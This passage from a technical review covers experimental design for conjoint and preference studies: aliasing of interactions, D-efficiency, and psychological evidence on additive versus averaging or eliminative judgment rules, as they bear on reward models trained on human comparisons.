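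*A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* describes a more cautious half fraction. The researchers tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to clinical audit reports to find out which changes made the reports more effective. In their design, main effects were aliased only with five-way interactions, and two-way interactions only with four-way ones. They assumed that interactions among four or more changes were negligible. Every fractional design needs an assumption of this kind, and the design's own data can't fully check it.

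### The number of interactions

With k attributes of L levels each, an additive model has k(L − 1) main effects to estimate. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of attributes, and each pair adds (L − 1)² parameters for its two-way interaction. For attributes with three levels, the counts are as follows:

| Attributes | Main effects | Two-way interactions | Three-way interactions | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
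| 3 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 243 |
| 10 | 20 | 180 | 960 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 40 | 760 | 9,120 | about 3.5 billion |

Continuous attribute scores need only one weight each, but the number of pairs still grows quickly. ArmoRM's 19 scores have 171 pairwise products, and a rubric with 20 criteria has 190 pairs.

Each interaction is also harder to estimate than a main effect, because it is a difference between two differences. In the earlier example, 73% of people prefer the warm version of a plain answer. About 40 judgments of that pair give an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that warmth matters. Detecting an interaction also requires judgments of a detailed answer with and without warmth. If only 38% of people prefer the warm version of the detailed answer, about 33 judgments of each pair give the same chance of detecting the interaction. If 62% prefer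 it, the interaction is smaller, and detecting it takes about 290 judgments of each pair. A factorial design can use the same judgments for many interactions at once, but small interactions still need a lot of data. A researcher who tests 180 interactions at the 5% level should also expect about nine to look significant by chance.

Prediction is even harder with data collected without choosing which combinations to include, because some combinations are rare. If 10% of responses are warm, 10% are detailed and the two traits are independent, only 1% are both.

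Researchers often respond by leaving interactions out. The systematic review *The use of discrete choice experiments to inform health workforce policy* covered 27 studies that used discrete choice experiments, a form of conjoint analysis in which people choose between profiles. It classed 24 as designed for main effects only, and just one used interaction terms. An earlier review had found two-way interactions in only 5% of such studies in health economics. The reviewers doubted that leaving interactions out was safe. For example, free transport may be worth more to a health worker in a rural post than to one in a city. The frequent use of additive models in this literature is therefore poor evidence that people's preferences are additive.

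### What an efficient design is efficient for

Researchers usually compare designs by how precisely they would estimate the parameters of an assumed model. Let K be the number of parameters and Ω the matrix of variances and covariances that their estimates would have. Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, give the standard measure:

D-error = det(Ω)^(1/K)

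The determinant, det, turns the matrix into a single number that is larger when the estimates are less certain. D-efficiency is the D-error of a reference design, ideally the best one possible, divided by the D-error of the design in question. Doubling the number of judgments halves the D-error, so a design with a D-efficiency of 80% needs 25% more judgments to match the reference design's precision.

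If people rate profiles with equal noise, the four tested profiles above have a D-efficiency of 100% for the additive model, the highest possible for any four profiles. If the model also includes b × c, the D-efficiency is zero, because b × c has the same values as a in these profiles and the two effects cannot be estimated separately. A researcher therefore cannot learn anything from a high D-efficiency about effects that the assumed model leaves out.

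For choices, D-efficiency also depends on the answer the researcher is looking for. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write the information in a set of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model as

I = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) × d × dᵀ

Here d is the list of attribute differences between the two responses, and p is the probability that people choose the first one. Ω is approximately the inverse of I. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice but less than 0.05 when 95% of people choose the same response. Shen and colleagues remark that a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either player is.

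Since p depends on the part-worths, so does the best design. Suppose sources and detail each have a weight of 1, in the −1 and +1 coding. An answer with only sources and an answer with only detail are equally good, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. An answer with both beats an answer with neither 98% of the time, and p(1 − p) is 0.018. The attributes differ by the same amounts in both comparisons, yet the even one is 14 times as informative. If people disliked detail, and its weight were −1, it would be the other way round. (A researcher can't use only even comparisons of this kind, since they reveal the gap between the two weights but not their size.)

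Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that reasonable guesses at the part-worths lead to more efficient designs than the traditional assumption that they are all zero. Scarpa and Rose add that a researcher can nearly always predict at least the sign of some part-worths, such as the one for price. But according to Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016), in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, a design built for one exact guess can quickly lose efficiency if the guess is wrong. A Bayesian design is safer because it averages over a range of plausible part-worths, and a sequential design updates the guesses as choices come in. Ribeiro and colleagues also found signs in four data sets that the design can affect how people choose, as well as how precisely their part-worths can be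 estimated.

The way answers are paired can also hide interactions. If a researcher knows nothing about the part-worths, the most efficient comparisons for estimating main effects pair each answer with its exact opposite, so that every attribute differs. When a detailed, organized answer is paired with a brief, disorganized one, the product b × c is +1 for both, so the interaction cancels out of the difference in value. The same happens in every such pair and for every two-way interaction. People could judge all eight profiles in the table this way, and their choices would fit an additive model with weights of 1, 1 and 1 however large the interaction was. To reveal the interaction, some pairs must differ on only one of the two interacting attributes, such as an organized and a disorganized answer that are both detailed.

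### A dispute over simulated choices

In *Effect of Experimental Design on Choice-Based Conjoint Valuation Estimates*, Lusk and Norwood (2005) simulated choices from known utility functions so they could compare their estimates with the true values. Every design they tried, including those meant only for main effects, gave unbiased estimates of what people would pay. Random designs and designs that allowed for interactions gave more precise estimates than main-effects designs, but a large sample could make up for a poor design.

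Each simulated option had three attributes with values of 1, 2 or 3, and each choice was among three options. In one set of simulations, the utility functions were

- −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃
- the same plus 0.2x₂² + 0.2x₃² − 0.5x₂x₃
- the same plus 0.5x₂² + 0.5x₃² − 1.25x₂x₃

Carson, Louviere and Wasi (2009) replied in *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* that these functions rank the 27 possible options in nearly the same order. The linear ranking has correlations of 0.997 and 0.926 with the other two, so a model without interactions was bound to do well.

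They also found that the test could miss errors. Lusk and Norwood had judged designs by willingness to pay for raising x₂ from 2 to 3 while x₃ stays at 2. For that step, the effects of the squared term and the interaction cancel, since 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 in the second function and 5 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.25 = 0 in the third, so the correct answer is 2 under all three functions. A design that led to estimates of both terms at, say, half their true size would still have passed.

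Carson and colleagues then gave a counterexample with three two-level attributes. The true weights were −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and every two-way interaction was 0.25. They simulated 480 choices per study and repeated the study 500 times. The average estimated weights were −1.04, 0.51 and 0.51 with all eight profiles, but −0.77, 0.15 and 0.14 with a half fraction of four profiles. In that fraction x₁ always equals −x₂x₃, so the choices determine only the weight of x₁ minus the interaction of x₂ and x₃, which is −1 − 0.25 = −1.25. The estimates of −0.77 for the weight and 0.50 for the interaction give a difference of −1.27, which is about right, but how that difference is split between the weight and the interaction is arbitrary.

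Lusk and Norwood drew a new random design for each of 500 simulated studies, so bad draws averaged out with good ones. Carson and colleagues criticize this averaging because a real study normally uses a single draw. They repeated the simulation with the linear function and 243 choices. Estimates of willingness to pay had a standard deviation of 0.38 with a main-effects design and of 0.41, 0.35 and 0.52 with three particular random designs. With the third random design, 4.6% of estimates were above 3, compared with 1.4% for the main-effects design.

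The reply is decisive on bias, because aliasing is algebraic and no sample size removes it. But we can't infer from the counterexample how much bias to expect in practice, because Carson and colleagues chose the interactions themselves. They point out that most designs in economics can't clearly identify interactions, so nobody knows what a typical case looks like.

The objection to random designs is weaker for preference data on language models. A dataset with thousands of different comparisons is more like Lusk and Norwood's 500 pooled draws than a survey that shows everybody the same few choices. Exact aliasing is unlikely in such a dataset. More likely problems are attributes that nearly always occur together and combinations that rarely occur.

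### Designs that allow for possible interactions

A researcher who isn't sure whether interactions exist can choose a design that does reasonably well either way. Mao and Kessels (2026), in *Simulated Annealing for Model‐Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies*, look for the design that maximizes

log det(I_main) / K_main + log det(I_int) / K_int

The first term is the information about an additive model, divided by its number of parameters. The second is the same for a model with interactions. Mao and Kessels average both terms over plausible part-worths. In their designs, some attributes stay the same within each choice, which makes the task easier for respondents and provides the shared levels needed to estimate interactions.

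They compared three designs of 24 choices between two options. The options had six attributes, one of which stayed the same within each choice. Efficiency is relative to a design made with knowledge of the true model:

| True model | Main-effects design | Interaction design | Robust design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 100% | 87% | 98% |
| Two interactions, at the largest size tested | 74% | 90% | 94% |
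| Average of ten cases | 84% | 91% | 96% |

If there are no interactions, the robust design needs about 2% more judgments than the main-effects design. If there are two large interactions, the main-effects design needs about 35% more judgments than the ideal, and the robust design about 6% more. The main-effects design still has some use here because a computer search for good choices seldom ends in exact aliasing. In the interaction design, the attribute involved in both interactions stayed the same in 15 of the 24 choices.

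Mao and Kessels also revisited a study of how the public ranks healthcare interventions. The original researchers had planned for 12 interaction parameters, but only two interactions, with six parameters in total, were significant. In simulations with 300 participants, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.071 for a main-effects design, 0.053 for the original design and 0.037 for the robust design. The robust design's error was about the same as the 0.036 for a design made knowing the final model.

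The participants are simulated and weigh every attribute, including those that are the same in all the options. Mao and Kessels acknowledge that real people may ignore such attributes, in which case their choices would reveal less about interactions than calculated. The method also protects only against interactions that the researcher listed beforehand.

### Choosing comparisons for reward models

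Human labels are expensive, so several groups have used the same theory to decide which responses people should compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes D-optimal design, which minimizes D-error, as particularly popular for this.

Shen and colleagues apply it to the last layer of a reward model, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of numerical features. In each round, the method picks a batch of comparisons that makes the determinant of I large, using the current model to estimate p. The whole model is retrained after the batch is labeled. They tested eight ways of choosing comparisons, using responses from three language models and prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The two D-optimal versions gave the best and most stable results, judged by how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt and by the quality of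 its top-ranked response. Existing reward models labeled the comparisons instead of human annotators, so the experiment measured how quickly one model learns to imitate another.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose all comparisons before collecting any labels. They generate many responses per prompt, which is inexpensive, and send only the most informative pairs to annotators. They choose pairs to maximize the expected quality of the language model after training on the labels, rather than the precision of the reward weights. They prove upper and lower bounds on the loss in quality that depend on the design (the choice of pairs) only through an information matrix. In experiments on film reviews and on conversations with an assistant, their designs needed fewer labels than common alternatives.

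Such a design can help detect an interaction between attributes only if the reward model has a feature for it. Suppose one feature in the last layer is high only for answers that are both detailed and organized. The interaction is then the weight of that feature, and a D-optimal design will favor comparisons that help estimate it. If no feature responds to the combination, a comparison scores no higher on the criterion for exposing the interaction, just as the four profiles with abc = +1 had perfect D-efficiency for the additive model. The features come partly from training on earlier comparisons. If those contained few detailed, organized answers, the model is less likely to have developed a feature for them. Shen and colleagues name the dependence on informative features as a limitation.

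A review with the same main title as the textbook cited earlier, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raises a related concern. Optimal-design methods often treat the reward model as roughly linear near its current estimate, but the quality of that approximation "has not been fully studied".

Even if the model learns the interaction, its features have no names, so the developer doesn't get an estimate of how detail and organization interact. The developer could compare the model's rewards for four versions of an answer, but this would show only what the model has learned, not whether people agree. The designs are better suited to correcting the weights. If two features nearly always rise together, the determinant is small, and the method looks for the rare comparisons in which they don't.

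The features in the formula can be named attributes. A developer with five attribute scores could put the scores and their ten pairwise products into d and choose comparisons to estimate all 15 weights, or use Mao and Kessels's combined criterion in case the products don't matter. Shen and colleagues and Han and colleagues instead represent responses by embeddings, the numerical summaries that a language model produces. The developer would also need a pool of responses with the right combinations of attributes, and language models may seldom write answers that are, for example, accurate but badly organized. Asking a model to rewrite answers with one attribute changed could fill the gaps, if the other attributes stay the same.

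## Experiments on how people judge attributes together

A design that can detect interactions usually takes more judgments, so whether to use one depends partly on how large the interactions in people's judgments tend to be. Psychologists and market researchers have studied this since the mid-twentieth century, and many of the early results supported models that simply add up the effects of each attribute.

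### Why weighted sums predict so well

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, predicted outcomes such as students' grades with weighted sums whose weights were partly random. A research assistant fixed the sign of each weight, so that a better score always raised the prediction, and drew its size at random. The assistant built 10,000 such models for each task. A 1974 review by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan made the results well known, and Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, lists them as correlations between predictions and outcomes:

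| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

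The fitted weights come from a regression on one part of the data and were tested on another part. Equal weights did better than fitted weights in three of the four tasks where the two were compared, because regression weights from small samples are noisy. Dawes estimates that fitting is worthwhile only with 15 or 20 observations per attribute, or 150 to 200 for ten attributes. Scores must be scaled to the same spread before they are weighted equally.

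The ellipses are the most instructive case, since the true rule is known and it is not a sum. Experimenters gave each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for its size, eccentricity and grayness. The formula contains only products, yet an equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.97 with it. To see why, suppose that each dimension varies independently and evenly from 0 to 1, and let a, b and c be its distances from the midpoint of 0.5. The formula then becomes

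0.75 + (a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ac)

The first bracket is a sum, and it accounts for 92% of the variance. The products are small because they multiply numbers that are never larger than 0.5. If the dimensions ran from −1 to 1, the midpoint would be 0, so only the products would remain and a sum would explain none of the variance.

Dawes calls a relationship conditionally monotone if more of each attribute is always better, whatever the levels of the others, and found in simulations that sums approximate such relationships closely. The ellipse formula has this property when its attributes range from 0 to 1, but when they range from −1 to 1, a larger i raises the value only if j + k is positive. If people like medium-length answers best, Dawes's finding doesn't apply to length until someone rescales it so that higher values are always better.

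These results don't show that people judge by adding up attributes. The outcomes in the table are mostly things like grades and diagnoses, and the equally weighted sum predicted them better than the judges did. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The coded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the overall ratings did not. A formula that predicts survival better than doctors do is useful, but a reward model is supposed to predict people's ratings.

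According to Dawes, linear models have also imitated experts' own judgments well, at least where more of each attribute is better. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called these models paramorphic because they reproduce a judge's verdicts without describing how the judge reaches them. In their 1978 and 1990 reviews of conjoint analysis, Paul Green and V. Srinivasan similarly treated the additive model as a workable approximation, even for consumers who follow some other rule. They noted in the later review that adding interaction terms often made predictions worse, because the noise from the extra parameters outweighed the gain in realism.

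### How a conjunctive rule can pass for a sum

Writers on choice experiments often repeat that main effects account for 70% to 90% of the explained variance, two-way interactions for 5% to 15%, and higher-order interactions for the rest. The figures appear in *Stated Choice Methods* (2000), a textbook by Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and Joffre Swait. No primary source for them has been found. The correlations from the 1974 review can't be the source, since they measure how well sums predict outcomes and do not divide the variance between main effects and interactions.

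Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence that people add attributes together, because main effects can explain most of the variance even when people don't. Suppose people follow the strict conjunctive rule from the earlier example, which gives credit only to answers that are both correct and clear. If half of all answers are correct, half are clear, and the two are independent, main effects account for 67% of the variance in value and the interaction for 33%.

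Noise in the attribute scores makes the rule look more additive still. Suppose a scorer judges each attribute correctly 80% of the time. The average true values for each pair of scores are these:

| | Scored unclear | Scored clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored wrong** | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **Scored correct** | 0.16 | 0.64 |

An answer that scores well on both attributes actually has both only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The scoring errors shrink each main effect to 0.6 of its true size but shrink the interaction to 0.36, because the interaction depends on getting both scores right. Main effects now account for 85% of the explained variance and the interaction for 15%, close to the textbook figures. Dawes had shown the same effect for continuous attributes, where the sharp corner in a conjunctive rule's boundary between good and bad flattens toward a straight line as measurement error grows.

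So an additive model can be a sensible choice when scores are noisy, even if people don't combine the attributes additively. If the developer later improves the scorers, the interaction's share of the explained variance grows from 15% to as much as 33%, and the additive model fits less well.

### Adding and averaging

The psychologist Norman Anderson tested the combination rule more directly in the 1960s. He asked people how much they would like a person described by a few adjectives. In one experiment, he made 27 descriptions by combining one adjective from each of three groups of three. If an adjective adds the same amount to the rating whichever adjectives accompany it, a graph of the ratings has parallel lines, and Anderson's lines were close to parallel.

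Parallel lines fit both a sum and an average. When every description has three adjectives, the average is the sum divided by three, so researchers have to vary the number of adjectives to tell the two apart. Anderson found that two very favorable adjectives gave a better impression by themselves than together with two mildly favorable ones. A sum can't produce this result, because adding mildly favorable adjectives would increase it. But four very favorable adjectives gave a better impression than two, which a simple average can't produce.

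Anderson accounted for both results by assuming that people start from a neutral impression and average it with what they learn:

impression = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s₀ is the starting impression, the other s values are the traits' values, and each w is a weight. Suppose all weights are 1, the starting impression is 5, a very good trait has a value of 9, and a mildly good one has a value of 6. Two very good traits then give (5 + 9 + 9)/3, or 7.7. Adding two mildly good traits lowers this to 7.0, while adding two more very good ones raises it to 8.2. The same mildly good trait improves a bad impression. In another of Anderson's experiments, people rated the statesmanship of US presidents from short biographical paragraphs. A middling paragraph raised the ratings of presidents who had an unfavorable paragraph and lowered the ratings of those who had a favorable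 one.

The difference matters whenever an attribute can be absent. The denominator of a rubric reward includes the criteria a response misses, so meeting another positively weighted criterion never lowers the reward. If readers average only what they find in a response, padding it with mildly useful extras would raise its reward but worsen their impression of it.

However, people do not always average. In *Adding and Averaging Effects in Impression Formation*, men and women rated economic status from sets of incomes. They gave higher ratings to sets with a larger sum when the incomes belonged to one person or one family, and to sets with a larger mean when the same incomes belonged to different members of a group. Each rule is reasonable in its setting, since a family can pool its income. A similar choice between adding and averaging arises when an attribute-wise reward model scores a response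 that contains several explanations or examples, and the right rule may depend on the prompt.

Later experiments found lines that were not parallel. In *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), people rated the overall morality of pairs of bad acts, such as taking a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbor's dog. The ratings depended on the average badness of the two acts and on the range, meaning how much the acts differed in badness. A model with a term for this range explained more than half of the variance that additive models left unexplained, though this fraction doesn't show how large the unexplained variance was.

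When people rate a personality described by two adjectives, one adjective tends to have less effect if the other is unfavorable. Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) discuss a much-studied explanation, that people give more weight to unfavorable information. Suppose a very bad trait has a value of 1 and a weight of 3, and other traits have a weight of 1. Leaving out the starting impression, replacing a mildly good trait with a very good one that is 3 points higher raises the weighted average by 1.5 if the other trait is very good, but by only 0.75 if it is very bad, because the very bad trait has three quarters of the total weight.

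This interaction seems to come from how people combine the traits and not just from how they use the rating scale. If people averaged the traits with constant weights but used the scale unevenly, rescaling their ratings could remove the interaction. Mellers and colleagues report that proper tests of this explanation, including those by Birnbaum (1974), do not support it.

### Eliminating and screening options

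People can also choose without forming an overall value for each option. Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that they often choose by elimination. In his model, elimination by aspects, a person picks a desirable feature, with a probability proportional to its importance, and drops every option that lacks it. The person repeats this with other features until one option is left.

For two options, features that both have eliminate neither. The probability of choosing A is therefore

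P(A over B) = (importance of what only A has) / (importance of what only A has + importance of what only B has)

Suppose answers A and B are equally friendly. Only A gives sources, which have an importance of 3, and only B gives an example, which has an importance of 2. The model predicts that 60% of people choose A, while a Bradley-Terry model with the same numbers as part-worths predicts 73%. If B has no advantage, the model predicts that everyone chooses A, however unimportant the feature that only A has. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small advantage makes A only slightly more likely to be chosen than B.

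But elimination and addition always favor the same option in a pair, because adding the importance of the shared features to both sides doesn't change which is larger. If we know only which of two answers most people prefer, we can't tell whether they used elimination or addition. This is another reason a sum can rank answers well even though nobody computes one.

With more than two options, the two models can also predict different rankings. Suppose a short answer and a detailed one each get 50% of choices, and someone adds a near-copy of the detailed answer. Under elimination, half of all people look for brevity first and choose the short answer, which keeps its 50%, while the other half split between the two detailed answers. In the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to several options, three answers with equal rewards get a third each. A developer who converts a choice among several responses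 into pairwise preferences may therefore mistake a response for a weak one because it lost choices to a similar response.

Screening is a simpler way to use elimination. A shopper might reject every camera above a certain price, then weigh the features of the rest. Timothy Gilbride and Greg Allenby built this process into a conjoint model in 2004. In their model, options that fail the screen are never chosen, and the choice among the rest depends on the sum of each option's part-worths. In a study of cameras, they estimated that 92% of participants screened on at least one attribute.

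That estimate comes from fitting a model to choices, so it doesn't establish that 92% of people consciously applied a cutoff. But it suggests that the same person can add up attributes over part of the range and follow a conjunctive rule elsewhere. For example, a better lens can't make up for a price above the person's cutoff. A conjoint study that offers mostly affordable cameras would seldom reveal this, and its part-worths would overrate excellent cameras that people can't afford.

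### Where attributes trade off

In 1989, Eric Johnson, Robert Meyer and Sanjoy Ghose examined when a compensatory model can imitate choices that follow other rules. They simulated choices made by rules such as elimination, then fitted logit models to those choices, the kind that conjoint analysts use. The models did much worse when the attributes were negatively correlated, so that an option good on one attribute was usually poor on another.

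Negative correlation also weakens the argument that the exact weights hardly matter. As Dawes points out, different weighted sums agree closely as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated. For two attributes X and Y with equal spread and correlation r, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r):

| Correlation between attributes | Correlation between the two sums |
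|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

The top row corresponds to helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2. If two attributes had a correlation of −0.8, two developers who disagreed only about which one should get double weight would produce uncorrelated scores.

The same thing happens with a wrong combination rule. Suppose people judge an answer by its weaker side, so that its value is the smaller of its scores for accuracy and clarity. If both scores vary independently and evenly from 0 to 1, their sum has a correlation of 0.87 with this value. But the sum can't rank answers whose scores add up to 1, even though people value an answer with scores of 0.5 and 0.5 at 0.5 and one with scores of 1 and 0 at 0.

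Choices among good options tend to be of this kind, because options that are worse on every attribute drop out early. In Denver in the 1970s, a dispute over police ammunition centered on stopping power and the risk of injury. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets under consideration were inferior to some other bullet on these measures. Any weights would have picked one of those eight, but the choice among them depended on the weights. The city adopted a bullet chosen with equal weights because the policymakers could not agree on any other weights.

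For reward models, this means that accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses may be a poor test of how a model combines attributes. A careless answer is often less accurate, less clear and less complete than a careful one, so almost any rule that counts these attributes in an answer's favor will rank the two correctly. The rules give different rankings when two careful answers make different compromises among the attributes.

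### Interactions in recent surveys

Political scientists now run large conjoint surveys with randomly generated profiles, which allow them to estimate interactions directly. But under the usual definition, an interaction depends on which combination of attributes is chosen as the baseline. In the earlier example, the plain answer is worth 0, the warm one 1, the detailed one 2 and the detailed, warm one 1.5. The interaction is −1.5 and is assigned to the detailed, warm answer if the plain answer is the baseline, but it is +1.5 and is assigned to the merely warm answer if the detailed answer is the baseline. An attribute such as a candidate's occupation has no natural baseline, so the choice is arbitrary.

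Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, propose the average marginal interaction effect instead. It is the part of a combination's effect that the main effects leave over:

π(a, b) = τ(a, b) − ψ(a) − ψ(b)

τ is the total effect of changing from a baseline combination to levels a and b, and each ψ is the main effect of one of the changes. In the example, detail has a main effect of 1.25 and warmth one of 0.25. Relative to the plain answer, π is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the warm answer, 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 for the detailed one, and 1.5 − 1.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the one with both. Choosing another baseline shifts all of these numbers equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. (The zero for the last answer doesn't mean that there is no interaction. That would require all the effects to be zero.)

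Main effects depend on how common each level is, because they are averages. The main effect of warmth is 0.25 if half of the answers are detailed, but −0.35 if 90% are. An additive model fitted to one mix of responses can therefore get the sign of an effect wrong for another mix, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Egami and Imai advise researchers to use the mix of profiles that occurs in the population they care about.

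They reanalyzed an experiment by Elizabeth Carlson in Uganda, in which 544 people each saw three pairs of imaginary presidential candidates and chose one candidate from each pair. The candidates varied in ethnicity, record in office, main promise and university degree. Sharing the voter's ethnicity raised a candidate's chances by 5.3 percentage points on average. The effect was 10.7 points for a member of parliament with a good record and about zero for one without a good record. The estimated interaction between ethnicity and record had a range of 5.4 points, as much as the main effect of ethnicity.

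The interaction can change which candidate the sum of the main effects favors. For example, a voter might compare a businessman of their own ethnicity with a member of parliament of another ethnicity, neither with a good record. Ethnicity favors the businessman by 5.3 points and occupation counts against him by 4.7, so the main effects alone put him 0.6 points ahead. The interaction subtracts 3.0 points, which puts him 2.4 behind. This reversal is somewhat uncertain, since the interaction was nonzero in 89% of resampled datasets, just short of the 90% that Egami and Imai required. They also assumed there were no three-way interactions, because the sample was too small to estimate them.

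An attribute can matter even when its main effect is close to zero. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, reanalyzed a survey in which Americans chose which of two immigrants to admit. On average, it made little difference whether an immigrant came from Mexico or from Europe. To test whether the difference mattered in any way, Ham and colleagues used a flexible model to look for patterns and compared the result with what random reassignment of the countries would produce. They found that it did matter. The test does not measure the size of the effect, which may come from differences between respondents instead of interactions between an immigrant's attributes.

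Differences between people can create an interaction that no single person has. Suppose half of all readers value detail at 3 and warmth at 0, the other half value warmth at 3 and detail at 0, and each reader adds the two values. Compared with a plain answer, 73% of readers prefer the detailed one and 73% prefer the warm one. A Bradley-Terry model that adds the two effects predicts that 88% prefer the answer with both, but the true figure is 95%. Reward models usually pool the choices of many annotators, so some of the interactions in their data may arise this way.

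Such groups are hard to find in the immigration survey, which had over 1.4 million possible profiles but only 1,407 respondents, who made five choices each. Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*, handled this by sorting respondents with similar preferences into a few groups and merging attribute levels that had similar effects. One relatively prejudiced group appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries such as Iraq.

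Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally, so there were only eight possible proposals. Each person judged nine pairs, for a total of 128,151 choices. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, and the other two attributes changed it by about 3 points each.

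The interactions were small. In a model with all two-way interactions, these were the estimates:

| Interaction | Estimate (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and government | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Safety and international | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Government and international | 0.7 | 0.8 |

None of the two-way interactions differs significantly from zero. When Lundgren and Tallberg added the three-way interaction, it was −1.9 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is also not significant. In that model, the interaction between safety and government rose to 2.3 points, with a p-value of 0.027. They conclude that an additive model is a reasonable approximation.

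That is clearly right for the preference for safety, since an interaction of 2 points can't overturn a main effect of 12. It is less clear for government authority, whose main effect of 3 points is not much larger than the interaction. The estimates also average over people who disagree. For example, respondents in Brazil slightly preferred technology firms to governments, and Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules. Opposite interactions in different countries could therefore partly cancel out.

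## Conjoint predictions checked against held-out and real choices

If an additive model describes people's judgments well, it should also predict choices that weren't used to fit it. Conjoint analysts often test this by setting aside some survey choices. A few researchers have also compared surveys with real decisions.

### Holdout tasks and hit rates

A holdout task is a survey choice that the analyst leaves out when estimating part-worths. *What are holdout choice sets and holdout respondents?*, a guide from the survey software company Conjointly, explains the usual check. The analyst adds up each respondent's part-worths for every option in the task and predicts that the respondent chose the option with the highest total. The hit rate is the share of tasks in which this prediction is right. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs of responses is a hit rate for tasks with two options.

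Guessing gives a hit rate of 50% with two options and 33% with three. The best achievable rate is usually well below 100%, because people do not always choose the option they value most. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer's value is 1 higher than the other's, even someone who knew the true values would be right only 73% of the time. With three options, one of them 1 ahead of the other two, the limit is 58%. No single hit rate therefore counts as good in every case. A rate of 55% is close to the limit in this three-option example but only slightly better than guessing with two options.

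Prediction accuracy also depends on how the part-worths are estimated. In a survey of German and Polish cola consumers, choice-based conjoint analysis had predicted much better than the traditional ratings-based kind. Baier, Pełka and colleagues, in *TCA/HB Compared to CBC/HB for Predicting Choices Among Multi-Attributed Products*, improved the traditional kind's predictions by estimating its part-worths with hierarchical Bayes, which uses all respondents' answers to stabilize each person's estimates. A low hit rate can therefore come from noisy part-worth estimates rather than a wrong combination rule.

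Hit rates also don't measure the size of a predicted lead. If 73% of people prefer A to B and a model predicts 88%, its hit rate is the same as if it had predicted 73%. Analysts can catch this error by measuring the average gap between predicted and actual choice shares. The software package *validateHOT* (Schramm and Lichters, 2025) includes this measure among several for checking predictions. Sawtooth Software, another survey company, advises analysts to shrink all the part-worths by the same factor if a model overpredicts the most popular options. This improves the predicted shares without changing any ranking.

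Whether a holdout task tests new combinations depends on how many of the survey's profiles the respondent has already seen. Six attributes with three levels each give 729 possible profiles, and a respondent who makes 12 choices among three random profiles sees at most 36 of them, so most profiles in a holdout task are new to that respondent. If the whole survey uses only 16 profiles, most of those in the holdout task are repeats.

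Even a profile that is new to one respondent usually comes from the same design as the others. This is a serious weakness if the design aliases an interaction with a main effect. In the earlier example with sources, detail and organization, holdout tasks made from the four tested profiles would have shown no error, although the additive model was wrong about every other profile. Analysts can avoid this by writing the holdout tasks themselves, and the most useful tasks for checking additivity have profiles from outside the design. Sawtooth Software recommends using holdout tasks to test specific products that a company is considering.

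### Swiss votes on citizenship

Holdout tasks are still survey questions, and people may act differently when a choice has consequences. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that intentions may predict behavior less well when the personal risk is high.

Switzerland was an unusually good place to compare conjoint predictions with real choices. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and then voted in secret. Because researchers know what the leaflets contained, they can estimate how much each attribute affected the vote, with little risk that voters were influenced by facts missing from the data.

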